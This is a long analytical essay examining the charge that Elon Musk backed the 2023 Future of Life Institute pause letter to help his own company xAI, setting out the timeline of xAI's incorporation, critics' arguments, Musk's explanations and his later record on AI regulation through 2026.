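# The charge that Elon Musk and other signatories backed the 2023 AI pause letter to help their own AI companies

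## The pause letter and the founding of xAI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and at the time also ran Twitter, was probably the best-known signatory. He had registered his own AI company that same month. When the press found out in April, critics said he wanted his rivals, above all OpenAI, to pause so that he could catch up. People have since made this charge of self-interest against other signatories with AI businesses, and at times against the letter as a whole. The pause never happened. Musk's company, xAI, went on to build the Grok models, and his motives came up again in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026.

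The two sides agree on most of what happened in the spring of 2023 but disagree about what it shows about Musk's motives. Some retellings get the order of events or the ownership of the hardware wrong, and either mistake changes how strong the charge looks.

### What FLI asked for and who signed

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asks all AI labs to stop immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". GPT-4 was the language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had just released. Training is the computation that produces a model, and it takes weeks or months. The letter asks for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs cannot arrange it quickly, the letter calls on governments to impose a moratorium.

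The labs were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which independent outside experts would audit. FLI also wanted governments to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, impose liability for harm caused by AI and fund safety research, among other measures. Nobody could have finished all that by the autumn, as FLI conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its answers to critics, posted on 31 March.

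The demand was much narrower than the headlines about it. FLI stated in the letter that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general, and added in the FAQs that companies could keep using systems already on the market. ChatGPT, including GPT-4, could have stayed online, and research below the GPT-4 level could have continued. FLI believed that only "a very small pool of actors" could train anything above that level, and it addressed the request to them. Someone founding an AI company that spring could have hired engineers, bought chips and trained a first model without breaching the pause, as long as the model was no more powerful than GPT-4.

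It is less clear exactly which training runs the pause would have covered, since the field had no agreed measure of how powerful a model is. FLI suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in and halting runs above some threshold, but it did not specify a number.

FLI's staff wrote the text in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. FLI says the other signatories, who would include Musk, had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. The Financial Times wrote that Musk "led" the letter, in an article reposted as Today in the Markets' *Elon Musk plans artificial intelligence start-up to rival OpenAI*, but gave no evidence for this. FLI is not a neutral source, and eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, a news report from April 2023,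 describes it as "Musk-funded". Still, FLI's account of the drafting is the only specific one, and it gives Musk no role beyond signing.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the morning of 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported on it in *Fortune*. The count stood at 27,565 on 5 May, when the Future of Life Institute made a PDF copy listing a selection of the most prominent signatories, and it later passed 31,000. The selection begins with Bengio, who won the Turing Award, and Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. It also includes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Most of the people listed are academics, but a few were running AI companies, among them Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which makes image-generation software, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI lab.

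Musk is listed fourth among the signatories, as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter". His entry doesn't mention X.AI Corp., although by 5 May the company was eight weeks old and the press had known about it for three weeks. The omission may mean little, because the entries are one-line descriptions and it isn't clear whether the signatories or FLI's staff wrote them.

Some of the earliest names on the letter were false. The text had leaked onto social media while under embargo, and people added other people's names without their consent. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list, and Musk's signature is not in dispute.

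### From the Nevada filing to Grok

Musk was taking his own steps into AI around the time of the letter, and the public learned of them out of order.

| Date (2023) | Event | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI Corp. in Nevada | 14 April |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | The same day |
| 22 March | Date that FLI puts on the pause letter | 28–29 March |
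| Not known | Musk or Twitter buys about 10,000 AI chips | April, shortly before the 14th |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI | The same day |
| November | xAI releases Grok | The same month |

Musk was considering a company before any of these dates. In late February The Information, a technology news site, reported that he was approaching researchers about a laboratory to rival OpenAI, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced by FileHippo (2023). One of them was Igor Babuschkin, formerly of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, according to a Bloomberg story that TTNews ran as *Elon Musk Plans Startup to Rival OpenAI, Report Says*. Musk had helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and had left its board in 2018. A close reader of the trade press could therefore have known of his ambitions a month before the letter came out, but could not have known that he already had a company when it did.

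Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reports that X.AI was registered in Las Vegas as a Nevada corporation on 9 March, with 100 million authorised shares, Musk as sole director and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, as secretary. CryptoSlate's *Elon Musk to develop artificial intelligence, founds new corporation X.AI* adds that the company had $100,000 of capital and that the filing contains no business plan. Nothing in the filing except the name indicates that the company would work on AI. The filing alone therefore proves only that Musk wanted a corporate shell called X.AI in early March, but the February reports of recruiting make it reasonable to read the shell as the start of an AI laboratory.

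In an April 2025 court document, OpenAI (2025) described X.AI Corp. as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. This description came from an opponent two years after the founding, and the status does not appear in the Fox Business and eNCA reports of April 2023.

Accounts of the letter use one of two dates. FLI dates it to 22 March, thirteen days after xAI's incorporation, but the wider public saw it about a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023) shared the text on an online forum in *FLI open letter*, a post time-stamped 04:04 on 29 March. If the forum's clock ran on universal time, that was just after midnight in New York and the evening of 28 March in California. Kahn's article appeared at 6:34 a.m. Eastern time on 29 March.

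The date Musk signed is not known. FLI's list of signatures has no dates, and the news reports record only that he had signed. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by the Quebec institute that Bengio directed, gives 29 March as the date he and hundreds of others co-signed. But the letter made the news that day, and Bengio had advised on the text beforehand, so Mila may have used the date of publication.

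For Musk one can at least narrow it down. Kahn already had his name on the morning of 29 March. At the other end, the published letter takes GPT-4 as its yardstick and carries a footnote to an ABC News item of 16 March. Unless FLI added that footnote afterwards, or showed Musk an earlier draft, he signed between 16 and 29 March, which is one to three weeks after he incorporated the company. (The eNCA report puts the gap at "several weeks", which is a little generous.)

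In April, a few days before the Nevada filing surfaced, Business Insider, citing unnamed people familiar with the company, reported that Musk had bought roughly 10,000 GPUs for an AI project at Twitter. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the standard chips for training large AI models. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* repeats the sources' claim that the chips were meant for one of Twitter's two remaining data centres. One source reasoned that Twitter would have little cause to spend so much on GPUs if it did not mean to use them for AI. Data Center Dynamics put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars and said the chips were for a large language model, the type of system that ChatGPT runs on. It added that the reports left it unclear whether Musk had bought the chips himself or through Twitter.

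On Friday 14 April reporters found the Nevada filing, and the same day the Financial Times reported that Musk was assembling a team and talking to investors about a start-up to compete with OpenAI. He announced the company under the name xAI on 12 July. Fortune (2023) noted at the launch that he and Birchall had incorporated it in March. Its first model, Grok, followed in November as a rival to OpenAI's chatbot, and as late as September 2024 only paying subscribers to X (formerly Twitter) could use it. By the spring of 2026 xAI was no longer a separate business. Malay Mail's *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* (2026) describes it as "recently absorbed into SpaceX".

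### Two common errors

Many accounts wrongly say that Musk signed the letter before he founded xAI. Fortune (2024), for example, wrote that xAI was "founded only in July of last year", although the magazine's own launch report had mentioned the March incorporation. The mistake is understandable because Musk announced the company in July, and even people who followed the story in April heard about the letter about two weeks before they heard about the incorporation filing.

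The mistaken July date favours Musk because it allows for the possibility that he asked for a pause in good faith and decided to compete only after the labs had ignored it for three months. He had in fact founded the company before he signed, which rules out that account, at least in its simple form. The dates do not prove that he signed out of self-interest, since he could have registered the company expecting that nobody would stop and still have preferred that everybody did. But anyone defending Musk has to accept that he was already preparing to compete when he signed the letter.

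The other error, which works against Musk, is about the GPUs. Business Insider's sources had described a project at Twitter, but within days of its report, writers were assigning the 10,000 chips to the new company. PC Gamer's *Calling for a pause on AI experimentation then spending millions on GPUs* says they were going to "a generative AI project known as X.AI Corp", and ETCentric's *Elon Musk Announces New Artificial Intelligence Venture X.AI* says X.AI has "a handful of staff and 10,000 Nvidia GPUs".

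The link between xAI and GPUs was more than a guess by the press. The Financial Times, citing its own unnamed sources, reported that Musk had secured thousands of Nvidia processors for the new venture, and Bloomberg repeated the claim the same day. According to the Financial Times, the venture was separate from Musk's other companies, though it might train its model on Twitter's content and borrow computing resources from Tesla. The other report, also based on anonymous sources, placed about 10,000 GPUs at Twitter. The two reports may describe a single purchase that different insiders understood differently, or two purchases, so treating the two batches as one is an inference.

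Musk told the BBC that week that "everyone and their dog" seemed to be buying GPUs, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Connecticut. He said his companies Twitter and Tesla were certainly buying them but didn't mention X.AI, so his answer doesn't settle the question either.

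## The case that Musk wanted a pause in order to catch up

Critics have made three different accusations against Musk over the pause letter. The strongest is that he signed it to stall OpenAI while he built a competitor. A weaker one is that he hid a business interest that readers of the letter should have known about. The weakest is that his conduct contradicted his signature, whatever his reasons for signing. People often switch between these accusations, but each needs different evidence. Someone who sincerely fears AI can still fail to mention a conflict of interest, and can behave inconsistently without having planned to gain by it.

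### What the critics said

The accusation of stalling came first, within about a day of the letter's release. In *The Absurdity of the Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, the newsletter writer Ben Parr argued that FLI had addressed the letter to the whole industry but aimed it at OpenAI, since the pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. He wrote that Musk was reportedly working on a competitor to ChatGPT, and that forcing his "chief rival" to stop would help him build it. Parr called Musk's motives "suspect" but thought most of the other signatories were well-intentioned.

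A Forbes writer made a similar case that week, arguing that Musk had been happy to see AI developed at breakneck speed while he was funding OpenAI, and wanted development to stop only once OpenAI had become the front-runner without him.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, took up the charge on CNBC the following week (on Wednesday 5 April, according to CoinGape's *LinkedIn Cofounder Criticizes Elon Musk For Stance On AI Tech*). Jackson reports in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman takes another dig at Elon Musk* that he said some of the push for a pause was less than well-intentioned, along the lines of "Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up". That remark doesn't name Musk and could cover other signatories, but Hoffman went on to say that Musk tends to think a thing is great only if he does it himself. Hoffman also argued that slowing down would make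 AI less safe, because he believed larger models are easier to align with human interests.

Both men spoke before the press reported the GPU purchase or discovered X.AI Corp. Parr relied on The Information's February report that Musk was recruiting.

Some of the early criticism had little to do with OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor who thought a pause was a good idea but called it "deeply hypocritical" of Musk to sign because Tesla had fought so hard against accountability for its self-driving software. Fox News' *Elon Musk's call to pause AI developments 'exactly correct'* connected the signature to Musk's campaign against "woke" AI, his term for chatbots with what he saw as politically correct safeguards. That motive would be political, but it overlaps with the commercial one because Musk was recruiting people to build an alternative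 to the chatbot he disliked.

When Business Insider reported the GPU purchase on 11 April, journalists had more evidence than Parr or Hoffman had had, but they mostly made the weak accusation, that Musk's AI project was inconsistent with his signing the letter. An AFP story, published by Gulf News as *Twitter working on AI despite Elon Musk call for global pause*, contrasted the project with his signature, as did Tom's Hardware. Fox Business' *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project* called the project "peculiar" given Musk's reservations about AI. PC Gamer joked that he was taking up "the very sceptre he attempted to block".

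Hoffman's own complaint changed in the same direction. Jackson reports that in a talk at the Milken Institute in May, Hoffman said Musk was trying to hire a whole team and set up an AI effort "while signing that letter". In that remark, Hoffman pointed out the contradiction but did not say why Musk had signed.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, revived the subject a year later. xAI had just raised $6 billion, and Musk was using the news to recruit researchers. LeCun replied on X with three reasons not to join, in a post that Mezha.Media reproduces and dates 27 May 2024. One was that Musk claims his employees' work "will kill everyone and must be stopped or paused", to which LeCun added "yay, vacation for 6 months!", as quoted by HR Grapevine (2024). The six months must refer to the pause letter. The other two reasons were that Musk promises results by next year and that he claims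 to be devoted to truth while spreading conspiracy theories.

Kahn (2024), in *Elon Musk's $6 billion xAI fundraise shows he's serious*, took the post as a charge of inconsistency, which seems right. Shibu, in *Meta's AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash*, reports that later in the quarrel LeCun listed "AGI will kill us all, lets pause" among Musk's "blatantly false" predictions, along with his promise of a million robotaxis by 2020. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.) LeCun was complaining that Musk's warning was wrong and that Musk was ignoring it himself. He did not suggest in either post that Musk had issued the warning to slow down competitors.

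The charge of inconsistency is partly right. FLI's letter criticizes an "out-of-control race" between AI labs, and Musk signed it while he was preparing to join that race. But the pause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, so his preparations would not have breached it. Tom's Hardware described him as having advocated "an industry-wide halt to AI training", which makes the contradiction look much greater than it was.

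On the middle version, Parr, Hoffman and LeCun do not accuse Musk of hiding anything in their statements. Forbes came closer when it suggested that he had tried to "launder" his concern about OpenAI through FLI, a charity he had funded, instead of speaking only for himself. But Forbes was accusing him of hiding his influence over the letter, which is hard to reconcile with FLI's account that he merely signed it. The case that he hid his company depends on the Nevada filing.

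### Musk's break with OpenAI

The motive critics allege goes back to OpenAI's founding. Musk helped set it up as a non-profit in 2015 with Sam Altman, Hoffman and others, and its backers together pledged $1 billion. He doubted the structure from the start, telling Altman in a November 2015 email, which OpenAI later published, that it would probably be better to have an ordinary corporation with a non-profit beside it.

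By 2017 Musk wanted to run OpenAI. TBPN Digest's *WSJ deep dive* (2025), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, says he demanded majority control and the role of chief executive, and that Altman blocked him by winning over fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), which draws on eight people familiar with the events, places the decisive clash in early 2018, when Musk told Altman that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google and proposed to take control and run it himself. The two accounts may describe stages of the same dispute. The other founders refused, and on 20 February 2018 OpenAI announced that Musk was leaving.

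Musk and OpenAI both said publicly that he was leaving because Tesla, which was developing its own AI, would compete with OpenAI for staff. There was some truth in this, since Tesla had already hired away Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's best researchers. But Semafor's sources said few people at OpenAI believed it was the real reason.

Musk also stopped funding OpenAI. He had promised roughly $1 billion over several years and had given about $100 million. OpenAI had announced that he would keep donating, but Semafor's sources say the money ended when he left, and that this left the non-profit unable to afford the computing it needed. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise capital, and within six months it had taken $1 billion from Microsoft. Musk later attacked OpenAI for both decisions, although his withdrawal had helped bring them about.

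OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Musk was "furious", according to the same sources. In December he cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's full stream of data, which it had under a contract that predated his purchase of the company. In February 2023 he complained on Twitter that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". On 15 March, the day after GPT-4 came out, he asked how a non-profit he had given about $100 million could have become a $30 billion business. On 24 March, a few days before the pause letter was published, he lamented in a meme that AI was now in the hands of "a ruthless corporate monopoly".

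The strongest evidence here is probably that Musk ended OpenAI's contract for data from Twitter, which he controlled, three months before the letter. That made OpenAI's work harder. Semafor doesn't give his reason, though, and Twitter was short of money, so he might have ended the contract no matter who held it.

It is fairly clear that Musk had a grievance against OpenAI, but what he wanted to do about it is more disputed. Kahn thought the xAI project looked like "sour grapes" and suspected that what Musk really resented was Altman's success. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima describes xAI as Musk's response to ChatGPT. OpenAI's lawyers took a similar line in March 2024, when they called OpenAI an enterprise that Musk had abandoned and "then watched succeed without him" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk*).

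Semafor's writer also saw ego and a wish for power, but credited Musk with a "genuine desire" to bring in AI safely, and added that Musk may believe he is the only person who can do it. Hoffman's remark about Musk's need to build things himself is similar. If they are right, Musk may have wanted OpenAI to stop because he thought AI was dangerous in Altman's hands and would be safer in his own. He would then have been both trying to hold back a rival and acting on a sincere fear.

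### From a motive to a purpose

Critics rarely spell out the whole argument for the strong version. It would run roughly like this:

1. Musk resented OpenAI's success and wanted an AI company that could rival it.
2. A pause would have held OpenAI back and left him free to build.
3. He had started preparing before he signed.
4. He kept quiet about it when he signed.
5. Therefore he signed in order to hold OpenAI back.

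Musk's public posts show his resentment, even if one discounts what unnamed sources say about his fury. His wish for a rival company is also on the public record, at least from the time he launched one.

The claim that a pause suited Musk rests mostly on the text of the letter. FLI set the ceiling at GPT-4, and Musk had no model in March 2023, so the pause would not have stopped him from doing anything he could already do. Parr goes too far in treating OpenAI as the only target, because any lab that planned to go beyond GPT-4, including Google's, would also have had to stop. Whether six months would have been long enough to help Musk is a separate question. If FLI's account of the drafting is right, he also didn't create the opportunity.

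The strongest evidence concerns Musk's preparations. The Information based its February story on two people with direct knowledge of the effort and a third who had been briefed on it. It also interviewed Igor Babuschkin, the researcher Musk wanted to lead the work. *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the 'woke' A.I. company* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Babuschkin said on the record that the project was in its infancy and that its goal was to improve the reasoning and factual accuracy of language models. The project was incorporated as a company on 9 March.

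The GPUs did the most to spread the charge, but they are weaker evidence than either. Nobody has established whether Musk bought them before he signed the letter. According to Tom's Hardware, Business Insider's sources also thought Twitter might use its new model to improve its search or target advertisements, and neither use would have made Twitter much of a threat to OpenAI.

Musk's silence is only partly documented. His entry on the list of signatories names three of his companies and leaves out X.AI. He could not be reached when Prakash was writing in February, and he didn't answer Semafor in March. In April, Twitter answered a question about the GPUs with a poop emoji, but it generally answered the press that way at the time.

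The omission affected what readers learned. On 29 March The Philadelphia Inquirer introduced Musk as the head of Tesla, Twitter and SpaceX and a co-founder of OpenAI, without mentioning in that description his plans for a competing laboratory. It then called Emad Mostaque's signature surprising because his company, Stability AI, competed with OpenAI in image generation. This gave readers a business reason to discount Mostaque's signature but not Musk's.

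Musk may not have meant to hide anything. Nevada's company register is public, his chosen lead researcher had talked to a reporter, and Semafor had reported on 24 March that Musk aimed to launch an AI start-up. Parr used the recruiting story against him a day after the letter appeared. But outsiders didn't know that the plan had already become a company. Musk arguably should have said so, and the middle version is right to that extent. The omission adds little to the case that he was stalling, though, because someone who signed in good faith could just as easily have left it out.

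Parr and Hoffman offer no direct evidence, such as a message or a witness, that Musk signed in order to hold OpenAI back. They infer this motive from the fact that he stood to benefit, but that inference works only if he thought a pause might happen. Parr weakens the argument by dismissing the idea of a worldwide pause as "absurd" in the same article. If Musk thought so too, he had little to gain from asking for one. A critic could reasonably answer that Musk gave up nothing by signing, so even a small chance of slowing OpenAI down was worth taking. But if he gave up nothing, his signature is also weak evidence of what he wanted.

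Critics have a stronger argument in the pattern of Musk's actions toward OpenAI. He cut off its data in 2022, signed the letter in 2023, sued it in 2024 and made a hostile bid of $97.4 billion for the assets of its non-profit in February 2025. Hoffman drew on part of this pattern in April 2025, when he said that Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company "while he's accelerating his own efforts" at xAI (Jones 2025, *Reid Hoffman*). Together, the four moves make it harder to believe that Musk never considered the effect on OpenAI when he signed. Still, the lawsuit and the bid came about one and two years after the letter, when xAI already had a chatbot on the market, so they are better evidence of his motives by then than in March 2023.

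## The case that Musk meant it and competed because no one would stop

A defender of Musk can accept nearly all the critics' facts, including the dates. On this reading, Musk had feared AI for years and wanted every lab to stop. He doubted that they would, so he prepared to build his own AI in case they carried on. His support for a pause would then have been conditional on all his competitors stopping. Governments often do something similar in arms control when they campaign for a treaty but keep their weapons until the other side signs. This position also fits the letter, in which FLI did not ask any lab to stop alone.

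Musk's fear of AI is older than xAI. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, cites a 2014 speech at MIT in which Musk compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon. In 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and called for regulation. He can't have meant those warnings to hold OpenAI back, because it did not exist in 2014, and in 2017 he was on its board, so new rules would have bound his own lab.

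Musk had also responded to his fear of AI by building it once before. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, the year after the MIT speech. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he described it as a counterweight to Google, which he said had "more or less a monopoly on AI" at the time. This is probably the best evidence that he signed the letter sincerely, because in 2015 he had no quarrel with OpenAI and nothing to catch up with. It isn't conclusive, because someone who mainly wanted to control the leading lab might have done the same thing both times, and xAI, unlike OpenAI, did not start as a non-profit.

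### Musk's explanations

Musk gave his earliest known explanation of his signature on 16 June 2023, about eleven weeks after the letter came out. At VivaTech, a technology conference in France, he said "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", but that he had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, adds that he repeated his call for strong regulation there.

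On 12 July, the day he launched xAI, Musk told two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, that he would pause "really advanced AI" if he could, but that it didn't seem realistic, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC San Diego. He had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way". Two days later he described xAI's aim as a "good AGI" that would be an alternative to Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, The Tribune reported. Krietzberg's *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* quotes him as stressing in 2023 the need to "create a third option" beside OpenAI and Google. He also openly called xAI "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, McBride and Metz (2023) report in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*.

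In November 2023, as xAI was releasing Grok, a user on X raised the letter with Musk. He replied that he had signed "knowing it was futile" and had just wanted to be "on record as recommending a pause" (Pringle, 2023). He gave a similar explanation in October 2026, when his biographer Walter Isaacson asked how the call for a pause fitted with building AI himself. Musk answered that no individual could halt a worldwide race and that he would rather take part than watch, according to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

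These answers are fairly consistent, though his certainty seems to have grown. In June he said he hadn't expected anyone to agree, and by November he said he had known that nobody would. He gave all of these answers after the labs had carried on and the press had discovered X.AI Corp. He may have told people in March that the letter would fail, but no such remark seems to have surfaced.

Musk's pessimism is still believable, because so many other people shared it. Two days after the letter made the news, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). He called the issue "sort of a collective action problem" and guessed that the people behind the letter had meant it as a conversation starter. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to warn about AI, thought that if the research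 stopped in America, it would happen in China instead. Anyone who followed the industry as closely as Musk did could have predicted that no one would stop.

Musk himself has since described a problem with the "third option". He told The Economist that founding OpenAI, from which Anthropic later split off, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which he hadn't intended. MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* quotes his conclusion that "all roads lead to acceleration" and that one can either be sad about it or "join the club". If his first counterweight sped up the race, a second one would probably do so too. He may not have seen this in 2023, and he could still have been sincere if his plan was bad. But xAI was an odd remedy for the race that FLI had complained about.

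### Ranking the outcomes

The existence of xAI doesn't prove that Musk never wanted a pause, though critics often treat it as proof. The owner of an AI lab can either pause or race. If we assume for simplicity that his competitors either all pause or all race, there are four possible outcomes. The table ranks them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) for an owner who sincerely wants a general pause and for an opportunist who wants to get ahead.

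| Outcome | Conditional supporter | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| All pause | 1 | 2 |
| Only I race | 2 | 1 |
| All race | 3 | 3 |
| Only I pause | 4 | 4 |

The conditional supporter would prefer that everyone stop. If somebody is going to build advanced AI anyway, he would rather do it himself because he trusts himself more than the others. The opportunist would prefer to build while everyone else pauses. His second choice is a general pause, because he is behind and it would keep the leaders from getting further ahead.

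If competitors race, both an opportunist and a conditional supporter, who would pause if others did, will keep building, because both prefer racing to pausing alone. They behave differently only if competitors pause, in which case the conditional supporter pauses too and the opportunist keeps building. That case never arose because the labs did not stop, so either of them would have had reason to found or expand an AI company after the failed pause.

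Both owners also have a reason to sign the letter, because both would rather have every company pause than have every company race.

Some people who fear AI would rank the outcomes differently. If they think every additional lab makes the race more dangerous, they will rank "only I pause" above "all race" and stay out whatever the others do. Musk's conduct shows that he wasn't one of them. But plenty of people want a rule for everyone that they wouldn't follow alone, and they aren't being dishonest. The charge of inconsistency is strongest if one assumes that anyone who signs such a letter should be willing to pause alone.

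FLI's terms weaken the test further because they let a newcomer build up to the level of GPT-4. Even if every lab had stopped, an opportunist in Musk's position would have looked just as compliant as a sincere supporter until he was able to build a more powerful system than GPT-4.

### Preparing early and keeping quiet

Musk's actions before any lab had refused to pause are more informative. He incorporated X.AI Corp. on 9 March, before FLI had asked labs to pause. A supporter who expected the letter to work would have had little reason to start a rival lab then, whereas an opportunist would want to start as soon as possible to make the most of any delay.

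Someone who sincerely wanted a pause but thought the labs would probably carry on would also start early, though. If being the only one to pause is his worst outcome, waiting for the labs' answer just puts him further behind. He also loses little by starting early if he turns out to be wrong, since he can stop. The early preparation does rule out that Musk sincerely wanted a pause and expected the labs to agree to one, but he has never claimed to expect that.

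His silence about the company is weak evidence in the same direction. A conditional supporter could have announced that he was starting a lab and would hold it to the pause if the others agreed. That would have shown the other labs that he meant it, with almost no downside for him. Musk doesn't appear to have made any such offer. But he might have guessed that news of the company would discredit the letter, as it partly did in April, and a sincere supporter would have wanted to avoid that. He may also have thought the company didn't matter to the letter. Asked about the omission at the 2026 trial, he called the letter "open" and "non-binding", according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

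Some invented numbers may help show how much this evidence should change a reader's mind. Suppose that 90% of opportunists would have prepared before the labs answered, and that 60% of sincere supporters with Musk's money and ambitions would have too. A reader who started out thinking the two equally likely should then put the chance that Musk was an opportunist at 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). Suppose also that 90% of opportunists would have kept quiet about the company, compared with 70% of such sincere supporters. If the silence counts as separate evidence, the chance rises to about 66%.

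The result depends heavily on the estimate that six in ten sincere supporters would have prepared so early. If only two in ten would have, the result is about 85%. The other signatories aren't a good basis for choosing between these numbers. A critic might cite them for the lower one because hardly any were starting AI labs, but most were academics with neither the money nor the wish to run one. It matters more whether Musk expected the letter to fail when he signed it. If he did, preparing early was the natural thing to do, and six in ten may even be too low.

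### Testing the "futile" defence

Musk's expected gain from stalling OpenAI was the value of a six-month delay multiplied by the chance of getting one. If he thought that chance was near zero, as the "futile" post implies, he could expect to gain almost nothing. This seriously weakens the claim that he signed as part of a plan to catch up.

Musk's statement that he knew the pause was futile doesn't rule out that he signed opportunistically. He gave up nothing by signing, and he could have gained even if the letter failed. FLI's text presented the leading labs as reckless, which was useful to Musk because he was about to recruit for a supposedly more responsible one.

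The defence also makes Musk's signature weaker evidence of his sincerity. People usually take a signature as a sign of sincerity because the signatory might have to live with the result. If Musk was sure there would be no pause, he could have signed to look responsible even if he privately opposed one. Musk says he wanted to be on record, which may well be true, but someone protecting his image could say the same.

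Musk gave the explanation in his "futile" post afterwards, when a user on X had brought up an apparent contradiction, so it is unclear how far to trust it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls Musk an "unreliable narrator" who often says things he could easily find out to be false, but credits him with many sincere beliefs. The explanation fits the circumstances, since others also expected the letter to fail, but it can't establish by itself what he thought in March.

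### His record since the letter

Musk's later conduct is weaker evidence of his motives in March 2023, but some of it risked more than signing the letter did. In August 2024 he wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have applied to xAI as its models grew, so Musk was backing a rule that could have bound his own company. It would also have bound his rivals, which weakens the evidence, but an owner who cared only about xAI's freedom to build could easily have said nothing.

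Musk kept warning about AI while raising money to build it. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes bad'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported his estimate as xAI was collecting billions from investors. This looks bad, but someone who supported a pause only if others paused too would do the same once competitors kept building.

Musk's tone changed in July 2025, when he replied to a post about Colossus, xAI's data centre with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. He wrote that he had resisted AI for too long: "Living in denial. Now it is game on." Outlook Business' *xAI CEO Musk Says He "Resisted AI Too Long"* describes this as a shift from caution to competition. Republic World's *'Was Living In Denial...'* (2025) reported the remark on 22 July. It could be read as the resignation of someone who has finally accepted that AI is coming, although "game on" sounds odd from someone who joined the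 race reluctantly.

xAI's handling of safety is better evidence of Musk's intentions than his slogan. If he was competing because he could build AI "in a good way", we would expect his lab to be more careful than the others. One early sign of this was the announcement on xAI's website at launch that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, would advise the company. But by February 2026, thezvi writes, xAI's safety team had left, and Musk responded that safety teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders. Musk might answer that he never promised that kind of caution. His approach to making AI safe has been to make it curious and truth-seeking, so he could believe he was keeping his word while others saw neglect.

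In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that at times he thinks that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", because the likeliest outcome is abundance for everyone. Three years earlier he had said he would press pause if he could. When he thinks this, he no longer supports a pause even on the condition that everyone stops. He hedged the remark, and it is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2023, but it makes his concern harder to describe as constant.

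His views on regulation have also changed. In the same interview he proposed that rival labs get a week or two of early access to one another's models, with the government stepping in only if a company ignored a security problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, notes that xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which other large AI companies already share information about threats. Musk wanted the scheme to start immediately, and he pressed for it again in September and suggested that China might agree to it, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*. The proposal would open xAI's models to its rivals, though early access is more useful to a lab that is behind. It would also require him to work with Altman. In July he said he would set personal differences aside, but when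 Isaacson asked in October whether he could discuss the plan with Altman, he answered, "He's so deceptive, it's crazy", as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* reports.

In September 2026 Musk came closer than before to the choice that separates the two columns of the table. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the labs should slow down so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Musk responded "Dario is right", according to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*.

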